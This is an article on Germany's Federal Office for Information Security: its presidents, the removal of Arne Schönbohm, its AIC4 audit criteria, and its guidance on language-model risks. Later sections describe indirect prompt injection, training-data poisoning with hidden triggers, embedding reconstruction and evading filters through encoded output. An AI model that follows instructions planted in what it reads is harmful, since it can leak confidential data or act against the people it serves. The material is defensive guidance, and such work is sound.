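# Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and AI security: its presidents, guidance and legal role

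## The office and its change of president, 2016 to 2023

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's federal cybersecurity authority. It is based in Bonn, had more than 1,500 staff in 2022 and answers to the Federal Ministry of the Interior. The office protects the federal administration's networks, advises public bodies, companies and consumers, warns about unsafe products, and certifies hardware and software. AI became part of its work under Arne Schönbohm, president from February 2016 to the end of 2022. Claudia Plattner has led the office since 1 July 2023.

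### Tasks and supervision

Two cases involving Russian software show how the office has used its powers to warn and to certify. In March 2022 it warned against the antivirus maker Kaspersky under section 7 of the BSI Act. In *Bericht der ZDF-Sendung „Neo Magazin Royale“ über die Führung des Bundesamtes* (2022), a reply to questions from the AfD group in parliament, the federal government said the office's own leadership was responsible for the warning. The other case began in December 2017, when the firm Infotecs applied for a certificate for an encryption product. The office refused because certification depends on more than a technical test, and section 9 of the Act rules it out where overriding public interests, including security policy, weigh against it.

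Supervision is a newer task for the office. In November 2025 the Bundestag passed a law to implement NIS-2, the EU directive on the security duties of important companies and public bodies. Euro Security's *BSI:NIS-2 implementation* (2025) describes the office's two roles under the law, supervising the companies covered and serving as chief information security officer for the federal administration.

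The BSI is not an intelligence service. The Record's report on Plattner's inauguration, *Germany’s new cyber chief to ‘intensify and focus’ work shaping European rules*, contrasts it in this respect with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The federal criminal police, not the BSI, lead on cybercrime. The BSI is also not a general AI regulator. Since July 2026, the main German authority for the EU's AI Act has been the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks.

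The interior ministry exercises *Fachaufsicht* over the BSI, meaning it supervises the substance of the agency's work as well as its legality. In practice, the ministry's head of cybersecurity met the BSI's leadership every two weeks in 2022, according to the federal government's October 2023 reply, *Abberufung des Präsidenten des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik Arne Schönbohm*. A state secretary, the rank just below the minister, usually spoke with the president every week.

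### How the office divides AI and security

The office distinguishes between several meanings of "AI security". In *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung*, a set of slides dated 19 April, Plattner (2024) sorted the work of the office's AI centre into five fields.

In *security for AI*, where the AI system is the target, staff study new threats and develop countermeasures. The threats include altering inputs so that a model gives wrong results, tampering with training data, and extracting confidential data from a model. Another is prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

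*Security through AI* means using AI to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on ordinary computer systems. *Attacks by AI* covers attackers' use of the same technology. Plattner's example was ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data for money. A programming assistant helps attackers write the code faster and with less knowledge. AI also helps them find and exploit weak points, write convincing messages for each victim across language barriers, and sift the stolen data. It can also guide the victim through paying in cryptocurrency.

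The remaining fields are standards and consumer protection. For standards, the office develops test criteria, methods and tools, which it aims to turn into norms for demonstrably secure AI systems. Plattner's slides explain that this work is needed because the complexity and special properties of AI systems make them hard to evaluate. Separating the fields is useful because success in one need not carry over to another. For example, a chatbot that resists every prompt injection may still help a criminal write a fraudulent email.

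### The removal of Arne Schönbohm

During Schönbohm's presidency, the office founded its AI centre in 2019 and published AIC4, its audit criteria for AI cloud services, in 2021. The affair that ended his presidency was unrelated to both.

Schönbohm had co-founded the Cyber-Sicherheitsrat Deutschland ("Cyber Security Council Germany") in 2012. It is a private association that advises companies, authorities and politicians, although its name suggests a state body. Schönbohm was its first chair and left in 2016 to head the BSI. The interior ministry had told its agencies in May 2015 not to support the association, and that instruction still applied in 2022.

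On 7 October 2022 the public broadcaster ZDF showed an episode of Jan Böhmermann's satirical programme *ZDF Magazin Royale*. *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag wegen Berichterstattung über angebliche Kontakte zu russischen Geheimdienstkreisen* (OLG München, 2026), a judgment of Munich's higher regional court, sets out the episode's argument: Protelion, a firm selling security software in Germany, was a subsidiary of Infotecs, which a former KGB member had founded, and Protelion belonged to an association founded by Schönbohm, the BSI's president. Böhmermann then read out a BSI statement that Schönbohm, as the association's chair, had not knowingly been in contact with intelligence services, and ridiculed the word "knowingly". The episode did not mention that Protelion had joined the association only in 2020, four years after Schönbohm left it.

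The German government told parliament in November 2022 that Schönbohm had had no direct contact with Infotecs or Protelion. It confirmed a few contacts with the association: a telephone call in 2016 about handing over the chair, a dinner talk in 2018, half an hour at a gathering in 2019 and a speech at its tenth anniversary in September 2022. The ministry had approved the anniversary appearance in advance, as an exception because Schönbohm was the association's founder, but it had not approved a draft of the speech.

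By 10 October, soon after the broadcast, news reports were citing government circles on a coming change of BSI president, and the ministry had taken over the office's press work on the affair. On 14 October state secretary Markus Richter telephoned Schönbohm to seek what the government later called an amicable solution. According to press reports based on Schönbohm's own note of the call, he was given a choice between moving to a training academy and being released from duty while the ministry investigated. The government has declined to discuss the details. Schönbohm then asked for disciplinary proceedings against himself, a step open to federal officials who want to clear their name.

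On 18 October 2022 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, banned Schönbohm from conducting official business, with immediate effect. The order rested on section 66 of the Federal Civil Servants Act, which allows such a ban "for compelling official reasons". Schönbohm remained a civil servant, although much of the press reported that Faeser had sacked him. A ban of this kind lapses after three months unless the employer opens disciplinary or similar proceedings. Verfassungsblog's *Erschüttertes Vertrauen* (2022) quotes the ministry's stated reason, which was that the allegations had lastingly harmed public confidence in the neutrality and impartiality of Schönbohm's conduct of office. This reason concerned the effect of the allegations, and the ministry insisted throughout that the presumption of innocence applied.

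The federal government's *Abberufung und Versetzung des früheren Präsidenten des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit*, a June 2023 reply to the opposition CDU/CSU group, describes how Schönbohm's presidency ended in a transfer. The ministry seconded Schönbohm to its own staff from 5 December 2022. On 1 January 2023 he became president of the Federal Academy of Public Administration, which trains civil servants. That post had been two pay grades below the BSI presidency, so the government had asked parliament's budget committee in November 2022 to raise its grade.

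The ministry had to find Schönbohm another post of equal rank because in 2022 the BSI president was not a "political official". German civil servants normally hold office for life, but the federal president may send political officials into temporary retirement at any time. In *Politischer Beamter* (2024), Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, accepts this exception for posts whose holders need the government's political trust and must continue to agree with its basic aims, but requires that the exception remain narrow.

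Section 54 of the Civil Servants Act now lists the president of the BSI as a political official, according to the July 2024 text on oeffentlicher-dienst.info. The rule covers anyone appointed after the post was added to the list or while a bill to add it was before the legislature. The bill was in parliament by April 2023 and became law that July, so the rule covers Plattner's appointment if Plattner is a civil servant for life.

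### What the inquiries and the courts found

The ministry's preliminary inquiry lasted about six months. In April 2023 the ministry announced that the public allegations against Schönbohm were unfounded and that it would not open disciplinary proceedings. Schönbohm received no public apology and no money. The federal government argued that the ministry had never publicly accused him and therefore had nothing to correct.

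It is unclear whether the broadcast was the only reason for Schönbohm's removal. The tabloid *Bild* published extracts from a ministry memo. According to the memo, the inquiry had found older breaches of duty that were too minor to justify removal, but the aim of removing Schönbohm had in any case been achieved. The federal government replied that the press had taken leaked papers out of context and that the inquiry had been open-ended. It denied that the ministry had compiled a "dossier" before the broadcast, but confirmed that in 2022 officials had drawn up an overview of difficulties in supervising the BSI, including Schönbohm's conduct as a manager. It said the overview was used to prepare for regular meetings with Schönbohm. There was therefore friction before October 2022, but how much it contributed to the removal is not publicly known because the government treats its reasons as a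 confidential personnel matter.

In June 2023 the government denied any contact between the ministry and Böhmermann, although in November 2022 it had reported two conversations between him and another state secretary that spring. It explained the discrepancy by saying that those conversations were about a project on online hatred and did not cover Schönbohm or the BSI.

In the Munich case, Schönbohm argued that the programme had withheld facts essential to a fair picture, including that he had personally told BSI staff to keep their distance from the association. He also said that the ministry had banned him from commenting publicly until April 2023, which made it impossible to defend himself. The government denies this and says that it took over only the office's press work.

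By 31 October 2022, Schönbohm had made his first legal challenge, an urgent application to the administrative court in Cologne against the section 66 order. Both sides declared the case settled after the secondment, so the court never ruled on the order. It closed the case on 22 December and ordered the ministry to pay the costs, because the ministry had made the case pointless by seconding him. On 30 August 2023, Schönbohm filed a full suit against the ministry in Cologne, and it was still pending that October.

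In the case against ZDF, the Munich regional court prohibited two passages from the programme and two from ZDF's website on 19 December 2024. heise online summed up the ruling as a finding that four statements were untrue. The court allowed Böhmermann's statement that the head of Germany's cybersecurity was a danger to it. The judges classed this as opinion with some basis in fact, because Schönbohm had continued to attend the association's events.

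Both sides appealed, and on 16 June 2026 the OLG München rejected both appeals and did not allow a further appeal. ZDF had argued that the jokes merely pointed to a gap in the BSI's careful answer. The judges held that viewers would understand them as asserting that Schönbohm had knowingly dealt with Russian intelligence. A court can prohibit an ambiguous statement if one plausible reading violates a person's rights, but when deciding on damages it must use the reading most favourable to the speaker. Schönbohm, who had asked for at least €100,000, received no damages, partly because the first formal demand to ZDF came more than ten months after the broadcast. The rulings concern what ZDF may say and do not decide whether Faeser acted lawfully.

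### Claudia Plattner and the question of independence

The BSI had no president for six months, during which its vice president, Gerhard Schabhüser, ran the office. He was vice president from 2017 until early 2025 (datensicherheit.de, *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Vizepräsident’*, 2025).

The ministry first spoke with Plattner about succeeding Schönbohm on 23 November 2022, while his urgent application was still before the court. It did not advertise the post, and Faeser made the decision. Plattner is a mathematician with degrees from Darmstadt and Tulane University in the United States, and came from management rather than from security research. According to the BSI, she had been chief information officer of DB Systel, the IT provider of the German railways, and then director general for information systems at the European Central Bank.

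At the inauguration in Bonn, Plattner named European rules as the office's main tool. The Record quotes the new president as saying there is "no point in trying to do cyber within one nation". The office would therefore "intensify and focus" its work on EU legislation. Within Germany, Plattner wanted the BSI to have a stronger role in relation to the federal states, which have their own cybersecurity offices. In slides from April 2024, Plattner offered the states security advice on AI projects and shared test methods, but noted that there was no legal framework for lasting cooperation. That November, Plattner (2024) told parliament's interior committee in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages* that the draft NIS-2 law needed considerable improvement to strengthen the BSI as the country's central cybersecurity body.

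The coalition that took power in 2021 had promised to make the BSI "more independent", and a year later the government was still examining options. In a June 2024 entry in the Lobbyregister, *Unabhängigkeit des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI)* (2024), D64, an association for digital policy, argued for going much further and giving the BSI the independence of the data protection authorities. Police and intelligence services can use an unrepaired software flaw to enter a suspect's device, while a cybersecurity office should want every flaw closed, and the interior ministry has an interest in both. D64 wants companies and citizens to be able to trust the BSI not to leave flaws open at the request of security agencies. It also opposed making the BSI's president a political official, which it saw as a step away from the coalition's promise.

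On that last point, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2023), the interior committee's report on the bill, briefly cites the increased political importance of cybersecurity. The bill dealt mostly with population statistics and infectious diseases. The governing parties and the CDU/CSU voted for it, the AfD voted against it, and the Left abstained. In the same month, the CDU/CSU was pressing the government over its treatment of Schönbohm.

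Plattner answered the independence question more carefully. At the inauguration, Plattner said that the BSI must always be able to "put facts on the table", but that the ministry has the right and the duty to weigh those facts against other concerns. Plattner added that an office on the sidelines cannot act. This reasonably describes an expert adviser's role, but it does not answer D64's objection, which concerns cases where the ministry would prefer that the BSI not present the facts.

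The old law did not protect Schönbohm for long either, since the ministry barred him from his duties eleven days after the broadcast. But it did require the ministry to claim compelling reasons, defend them in court and find him a post of equal rank. The government can remove a president who is a political official without meeting any of these requirements.

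## Audit criteria for AI services, from 2019 on

The BSI set up its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 because auditors needed new ways to check the security of AI systems. According to the BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the established standards for ordinary software do not transfer directly to modern AI systems, which are built differently. The centre coordinates the development of new test criteria, methods and tools, and is also the federal government's contact point for questions about AI.

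A tester can read the rules that programmers write for conventional software. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will treat a picture it has never seen. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), all BSI staff, reviewed the attacks this makes possible, mainly on systems that process images. These attacks include tampering with training data and altering inputs, often too slightly for a person to notice.

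From mid-2019 the office worked with the association of Germany's technical inspection agencies (TÜV) on requirements for AI in transport, where a car has to recognise a traffic sign even if the sign is dirty or damaged. But the first set of criteria the centre finished was for cloud services.

### What AIC4 covers

The BSI published its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* on 2 February 2021. The catalogue is meant for services that use "standard machine learning methods" and improve with training data. The BSI's question-and-answer page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, names the methods it had in mind as deep neural networks, and boosting and random forests, which combine many simple models into one. Typical uses are classifying images and processing text or speech. The catalogue does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns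 from rewards, or federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data.

AIC4 is voluntary, so a provider can sell an AI service without an AIC4 report. A report does not show that the service handles personal data lawfully. The BSI suggests considering an audit if machine learning could affect the security of the service, or if customers need to know how the provider uses it. Customers usually cannot see what safeguards a cloud provider has, and AIC4 is meant to give them that information. The BSI contrasts AIC4 with ALTAI, a list of questions from an EU expert group that companies use to assess their own AI systems. ALTAI also covers ethics and the environment, but an auditor cannot formally check a company against it.

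AIC4 builds on C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. The BSI introduced C5 in 2016, according to the cloud provider AWS. In the foreword to the BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), Schönbohm, then president, called C5 a "Speerspitze" (spearhead) of cybersecurity in cloud computing. C5 covers security requirements common to all cloud services, and AIC4 adds only those specific to AI. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires the provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 requires it to include AI-specific attacks in that process.

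A customer therefore usually needs both a C5 and an AIC4 report. The BSI would in principle allow AIC4 to be combined with a comparable catalogue instead of C5, but KPMG, which sells AIC4 audits, requires a valid C5 attestation first.

C5 has basic and additional criteria, and not every audit report covers both. An auditor checked Amazon's European cloud against both, according to heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025) on the Warsaw cloud provider CloudFerro covers only the basic criteria.

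The AIC4 criteria fall into seven areas. The table draws on the BSI's answers and on *Explainable AI*, an account by Cognigy, a German chatbot company that went through the audit in 2021.

| Area | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Security and robustness | Analyse AI-specific attacks, test for them regularly and take measures against them |
| Performance and functionality | Define and measure how well the service does its task, for example by its error rate |
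| Reliability | Provide enough resources, logs, backups and procedures for handling errors |
| Data quality | Use training data that are good enough, and plentiful enough, for the purpose |
| Data management | Take data from trusted sources, restrict access to them and document their use |
| Explainability | Analyse whether the model's decisions need explaining, then document the measures taken and their limits |
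| Bias | Look for systematic errors that affect information security, and reduce them |

The last two areas, bias and explainability, are narrower than their names suggest. The BSI has no mandate to rule on ethical questions such as the fair treatment of groups, so AIC4 deals with bias only where it affects information security. For explainability, the provider analyses how much explanation its service needs, and this analysis shapes what the auditor checks. The BSI considers it an open question how far anyone can audit explainability or robustness, because research has not settled the basics. In both areas, AIC4 therefore relies heavily on requiring the provider to disclose what it has done and where the limits are.

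### How an audit works

The BSI wrote the criteria but takes no part in the audits. The provider hires an auditing firm, which, according to Cognigy, follows ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts.

The provider first describes what its service does, how it runs and which controls are in place. Under the first edition of the BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, the auditor's examination includes this description. BSI rules also cover the auditor's qualifications and the reporting of exceptions, which are points where the provider falls short of a requirement.

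The auditor then tests the controls. According to BDO's *BSI C5*, an auditing firm's summary, the auditor assesses whether the controls are well designed for a type 1 report, and whether they worked over a period for a type 2 report. HKKG's type 2 opinion on CloudFerro covers the year to 7 June 2024. AIC4 audits follow the same pattern, and Cognigy's controls were checked for effectiveness a few months after their design was checked. The final report describes what the auditor examined, the tests and their results.

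Criterion SR-02 requires a provider's risk management to consider AI-specific attacks. Suppose a car maker wants to check its suppliers' brake parts with a cloud service that classifies photos of machine parts as sound or cracked. In one such attack, a dishonest supplier could alter its photos very slightly so that cracked parts pass as sound.

A requirement to "consider attacks" is too vague to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets out what a robustness assessment must specify: the system, the behaviour and the level it must reach, and the test conditions. In one example, a provider requires its current model to classify at least 850 of 1,000 test photos correctly after an attack program has altered them within a set limit. The model gets 960 right when the photos are unaltered, but only 610 when they are altered. The provider adds altered photos to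 the training data, a common defence, and the score on altered photos rises to 880. It also requires every new version to pass the same test before release.

The auditor reads the risk analysis, confirms that it includes the attack and judges whether the rule is a suitable control. For a type 2 report, the auditor also asks for the test records of all six versions released during the year. The provider can produce records for only five, so the report notes an exception for the version with no evidence of testing.

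The car maker learns from this that the provider takes the attack seriously and once failed to document a test. It must still decide whether 880 out of 1,000 is good enough for brakes, because the provider chose the threshold of 850 and the BSI's summary of the robustness criteria gives no minimum. It must also ask whether the test resembles the attacks it fears, since a model that withstands tiny changes to a photo may still miss a crack under a smear of grease.

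### What a report assures, and who has one

The BSI warns that having an audit report does not mean that a service is robust, reliable or explainable enough for a given use. The report's value depends on that use, on the auditor's qualifications and independence, and on how complete the report is. Customers bear the remaining risk. The BSI advises them to request new C5 and AIC4 reports regularly, for example every year, and to study them closely, because the office neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports.

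Companies have described the result in stronger terms. In *AIC4 Tested* (June 2021), Cognigy announced that its platform for voice and chatbots was "Officially Certified as Safe and Trustworthy AI". The auditing firm PwC had audited the platform, but the BSI says that no certification procedure for AIC4 exists. PwC also audited Deutsche Telekom's Conversational AI Suite. Riepl's post on Telekom's website, *Trustworthy AI for your customer dialogs*, lists "unbiased artificial intelligence" among the suite's selling points. An AIC4 report cannot support that claim in its usual sense because the catalogue does not cover fairness.

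These are the two attestations documented by name, and they are closely related because Telekom's suite runs on Cognigy's software. A later Deutsche Telekom flyer still advertises that the platform meets the AIC4 criteria. Cognigy wrote in May 2021 that many more companies were going through the audit, but the BSI has no count to check this against, because auditors do not report AIC4 audits to it.

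C5 has spread much further than AIC4. AWS's 2025 attestation alone covered 183 services. Demand is probably one reason, as BDO writes that clients and regulators increasingly require a C5 report. Providers have little reason to pay for a second audit against a voluntary catalogue if few customers ask for it. If demand does explain the difference, AIC4's weak uptake is due more to a lack of pressure on providers than to the quality of its criteria.

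### Language models and agents

AIC4 appeared almost two years before ChatGPT. The BSI first published a report on language models in May 2023, according to the version history in *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024).

Much of the catalogue still applies to such models. They are deep neural networks that process text, so they fall within its scope, and their providers need access controls, logs and error procedures as other providers do. SR-02 is also broad enough to cover new attacks, so a provider that ignored prompt injection today would struggle to argue that its risk management considered AI-specific attacks.

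The criteria fit less well in other places. An error rate makes sense for a service that sorts photos of parts into sound and cracked, but there is no single right answer when a user asks a chatbot to draft a letter. The data criteria are hard to apply when a company builds its service on another developer's language model, because it may know little about the training data. AIC4 also does not explicitly address some methods, including reinforcement learning, which developers now routinely use to train language models.

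Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or running programs. An audit of the provider does not settle how much damage an agent can do, because that depends on what the customer allows it to do. An agent with access to a company's mailbox, for example, could send confidential files to a stranger. Cognigy faced a milder form of this problem in 2021 with chatbots, which might give wrong answers if badly designed. Its customers design their own chatbots on its platform, so it concluded that they, too, had to act in line with AIC4.

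A recent comparison suggests that AIC4 is still largely up to date. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compares it with a newer catalogue by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The newer catalogue has 247 controls, including some against prompt injection. Bregkou found that AIC4 had no gap for 210 of the 247 controls, a partial gap for 34 and a full gap for 3. No other framework in the comparison matched the newer catalogue as closely, and the AI Act had no gap for only 50 controls.

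These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The Alliance's catalogue extends an older one for general cloud security, and only 13 of its controls are in the section on protecting models. Many of the others concern topics such as encryption and data centres, which C5 covers and AIC4 does not repeat, so C5 probably accounts for much of the close match. Bregkou also does not list the controls with gaps, which could well be the ones that matter most for language models.

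### The catalogues for finance and public administration

The BSI published its next catalogues during Plattner's presidency and wrote them for particular sectors. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, dated 2 June 2025, is intended to help banks and insurers across the EU apply the AI Act, so the BSI wrote it in English. It contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to a summary of the same title by the consultancy d-fine.

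The finance catalogue mainly adds suggested methods and tools for testing the AI system itself, alongside checks of documents. It also describes a process for applying the criteria. An AIC4 auditor looks largely at whether the provider has suitable procedures and follows them. The finance catalogue gives testers more help in judging how well the system performs, which the car maker in the example had to do alone.

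The catalogue links each criterion to articles of the AI Act, as iason's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* explains. This is useful because the Act is general. It requires high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a tester has to define that level in measurable terms. For a model that scores loan applications, a document check might establish whether the bank has set a minimum level of robustness and given reasons for it. A technical test might then alter applicants' stated income by one per cent and count how often the model's decision changes. Passing such tests gives the bank evidence to show a supervisor, who may still find it insufficient.

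The BSI issued a separate, non-binding guide for public administration. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, an article by a security consultancy, describes the guide's aim as the safe, transparent and traceable use of AI in public authorities. The guide covers an AI system from development through operation to decommissioning, and includes guidelines on risk analysis, documentation and regular review. It partly fills a gap left by AIC4, which gives customers information about a service but leaves them to work out how to use it safely.

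Neither catalogue replaces AIC4, and there is no sign that the BSI had revised it by December 2026. The BSI has made conflicting statements about revisions. On its general AI page, it says that it revises the criteria regularly. On its AIC4 page, it promises that a revision will cover reinforcement learning and federated learning, but also says that it has decided not to update the current version because international work on test criteria and methods is still moving fast.

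The BSI wants AIC4 to contribute to that international work and to European certification schemes. CEN is now preparing *prEN 18282*, a European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The draft covers attacks such as the manipulation of training data. Such standards can carry legal weight that AIC4 never had. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard under the AI Act, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

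## Guidance on the risks of language models, 2023 to 2026

AIC4 serves providers and their auditors. The BSI has a separate report for companies and authorities that want to use language models, *Generative AI Models: Opportunities and Risks for Industry and Authorities*. It has published three versions of the report since May 2023, along with shorter papers on programming assistants, system design and particular attacks. All of these documents are recommendations without legal force.

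### Three versions in twenty months

The BSI published the first version, *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("Large AI Language Models"), in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release and before Plattner took office. It is dated 3 May, but later versions give its date as 15 May.

According to CISPA, a German research centre for information security, its researchers published a set of vulnerabilities in February 2023, which led, among other things, to the BSI's report. They had also informed vendors such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which could not fully fix the problems. The researchers' paper, *Not what you’ve signed up for* (2023), examined what happens when the manipulating text comes from someone other than the user, and argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". The first version of the BSI's report already covered the danger that a web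 page or document can contain instructions that the user never notices but the chatbot follows.

On 18 July 2023 the BSI issued a formal warning about indirect prompt injection, which it translated into English as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023). The office called the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of applications that incorporate language models. Plattner had been president for less than three weeks, so the office had largely formed its position on prompt injection before Plattner could have had much influence on it.

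The second version, dated 4 April 2024, had the present title but still dealt only with language models. The office announced it on 10 April, according to DataGuidance's *Germany*. The first version had discussed countermeasures separately for each group of risks, which led to repetition. In the second, Alt and colleagues numbered the risks, gathered the countermeasures in one chapter and added a table showing which countermeasure helps against which risk. They listed 28 risks and 19 countermeasures.

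Version 2.0, dated 17 January 2025, added image and video generators but does not cover audio. Alt and colleagues say audio generators may be added later. They leave sound out of the discussion of video because most video generators at the time produced none.

The number of risks stayed at 28 because Alt and colleagues merged two entries into others and added two new ones: planting false content in the documents a model consults, and tampering with the programs that prepare its input. They also added logging and monitoring, which applies only to language models, bringing the number of measures to 20.

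The BSI also followed its own advice when it used a language model to help translate the report into English. It first considered two of the listed risks. The translation could not leak confidential information because the German text was already public, and staff proofread the result for invented content.

### How the report works

The report is for organisations that are considering generative AI, and it divides the people involved into developers, operators and users, with attackers as a fourth group. Developers include anyone who writes the standing instructions for a chatbot, so an authority that adapts a rented model counts as one. Each measure has letters showing which group can take it. "Should" marks strong advice and "can" marks an option. The first version also mentions a stricter rule that bars authorities from processing classified information through an outside provider's language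 model without further safeguards.

Alt and colleagues sort the risks by origin. Nine can arise in proper use. For example, a model may invent facts, reproduce prejudices from its training data or write insecure code. Seven concern misuse, in which the model works as designed but its user uses it to write fraudulent emails, fake evidence or malware. The remaining twelve are attacks on the model or on the application around it.

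The report also links risks and measures to the stages of a model's life, from planning through data collection and development to operation, so an organisation can see when it has to act. It can ask a provider about the origin of the training data while choosing a model, but problems with that data are hard to correct once the model is in use. An organisation that had no part in training the model can still restrict what an application may do.

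A grid of 28 rows and 20 columns links the risks to the measures. A cross means that a measure makes a risk less likely or less harmful, but the grid does not show by how much. Twelve measures, from choosing the model to checking its outputs, have a cross for indirect prompt injection. An authority that can take only three of them cannot tell from the grid which would help most. Alt and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is incomplete and that some of the assignments are debatable. They leave each organisation to carry out its own risk analysis and decide how much risk to accept.

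### The attack classes and the limits of filtering

The twelve attacks fall into three classes, which the BSI also described in a written statement to the Bundestag.

**Poisoning attacks** corrupt a model or something it depends on. An attacker might alter websites from which developers collect training data, or publish a manipulated model for others to download. Some poisoned models behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, so ordinary tests can miss the fault.

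**Privacy attacks** extract information about the training data, the data a model handles in operation, or the model itself. Despite the name, this information may be company secrets rather than personal data. One variant targets embeddings, the lists of numbers into which software converts texts so that a model can process or search them. Companies often store embeddings with outside providers, and an attacker who obtains them can sometimes reconstruct the original text, even though they look unreadable.

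**Evasion attacks**, which include prompt injection, manipulate the input so that the model misbehaves or ignores its safeguards. In direct prompt injection, the user writes the manipulating text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places it in a web page, email or document that the model later reads.

The office's doubts about filtering start from how language models handle text. Alt and colleagues explain that a model treats its operator's instructions, a user's question and the contents of a web page in the same way, and does not reliably separate instructions from material to work on. A filter in front of the model must therefore detect attempts at manipulation from the text alone. This is difficult because an instruction can be phrased in endless ways, and some characters are invisible to people but not to software. Attackers can also get around output filters by asking for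 the answer in an encoded form that the filter does not recognise. What should be forbidden also depends on the context, so a stricter filter blocks more legitimate text.

The office still recommends filters. It also suggests marking off outside text with special characters and training models on manipulated examples. These steps make attacks harder, but *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüssel für mehr Cybersicherheit in der Digitalisierung*, a magazine article about the office's AI security work, describes the protection from filters as mostly partial. Alt and colleagues went further in both 2024 and 2025, writing, "Currently, there is no way to completely and reliably prevent such manipulations."

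That sentence concerns the methods available at the time. The argument behind it explains why filters let some attacks through, but it does not prove that a model that keeps instructions and data apart is impossible. Either way, the most dependable safeguards for a system designed today lie outside the model. A model cannot reveal a file that the surrounding software gives it no access to, whatever instructions an email contains. Alt and colleagues therefore advise against using written instructions to a model to control who may see which documents.

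### An example: an assistant for incoming email

Suppose a city's housing department receives 400 emails a day and wants a language model to summarise them and send replies. It plans to rent the model from a provider and write the assistant's instructions itself, which makes it a developer, as the report uses the term. Its employees are the users.

Seven of the 28 risks need more work here, but many of the others need little attention. Misuse by strangers is a minor concern because only employees can give the assistant tasks. The department cannot prevent poisoning of the provider's training data and can only ask about precautions when it chooses a model.

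| Risk | What could happen | Measures chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the provider | The provider changes the model and the summaries get worse | Ask how the provider handles new versions, and repeat the tests after each change |
| Loss of confidentiality | The provider uses emails about tenants' income or illness for training | Choose a provider whose terms rule this out, and remove details the model does not need |
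| Misread text | A tenant asks the staff to cancel an old application, and the assistant cancels the current one | Give the assistant no power to change records |
| Poor output | A summary omits a deadline, or a reply invents a rule | Test the assistant on old emails, and compare drafts with the original email |
| Too much trust | Employees approve drafts without reading them | Train employees, and show which sentences a summary is based on |
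| Indirect prompt injection | An email contains hidden instructions for the assistant | Filter incoming text, restrict the assistant's rights, require approval before sending, and log each step |
| Extraction of stored information | A manipulated reply contains another tenant's letters | Let the assistant read only the current email and public guidance |

The department should consider the last two risks together. Alt and colleagues warn that prompt injection can have very serious consequences when a system reads text from insecure sources, has access to sensitive information and can send information out. An assistant with access to the whole mailbox would meet all three conditions.

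The department cannot avoid the insecure source, since the assistant has to read strangers' emails, but it can limit the other two. The assistant sees one email at a time, and the mail software lets it reply only to the address that email came from. The software also blocks images from outside servers, because a request for an image can send data to those servers. If an injection succeeds despite the filter, the attacker should receive little more than their own email and some public guidance.

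Some risk remains. An email may quote a long exchange that includes other people's data. Even if the assistant sends nothing, a manipulated summary can mislead an employee, for example by presenting a disputed claim as settled. The approval step, the last safeguard against injection, also depends on people paying attention. If checking a draft takes 30 seconds, 400 drafts take three hours and twenty minutes a day, and employees will be tempted to click through them. The report's grid has only two measures against this excessive trust, explaining outputs and raising awareness, which leaves the approval step poorly protected.

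The department head then has to decide whether this is acceptable. A more cautious design would let the assistant send only a fixed acknowledgement on its own. Employees would write or edit everything else, which would save less time but leave an attacker little to manipulate in the automatic replies.

### Later papers, two of them with France

The BSI has since applied this advice to particular kinds of system, partly with ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. Alt and colleagues cite the two agencies' joint paper *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) on two dangers in programming. Code written by a model may contain security holes, and models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

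The second joint paper, from 2025, applies "zero trust" to language models, meaning that no part of a computer system automatically trusts another, even inside an organisation's own network. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the French agency's web page on the paper, lists limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions among the recommendations. The general report already contained similar measures, but only as three of twenty items. The joint paper makes distrust the starting point of the design, which fits the office's view that prompt injection will sometimes succeed.

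In 2025 the BSI also published a paper on countermeasures to evasion attacks. It is for developers and IT managers who have already decided to run a ready-made model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. It is therefore more of a practical guide than the general report. ayedo's *BSI*, a summary on a vendor's blog, describes countermeasures on four levels. The first level covers the model and its immediate surroundings, and includes input and output filters and prompts that separate instructions from other text. According to the same summary, manipulated text can enter through logs and databases as well as through a user's prompt. The BSI does not promise immunity, but Security Affairs reports that the measures make attacks harder and limit the damage.

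### Agents, and the missing evidence of effect

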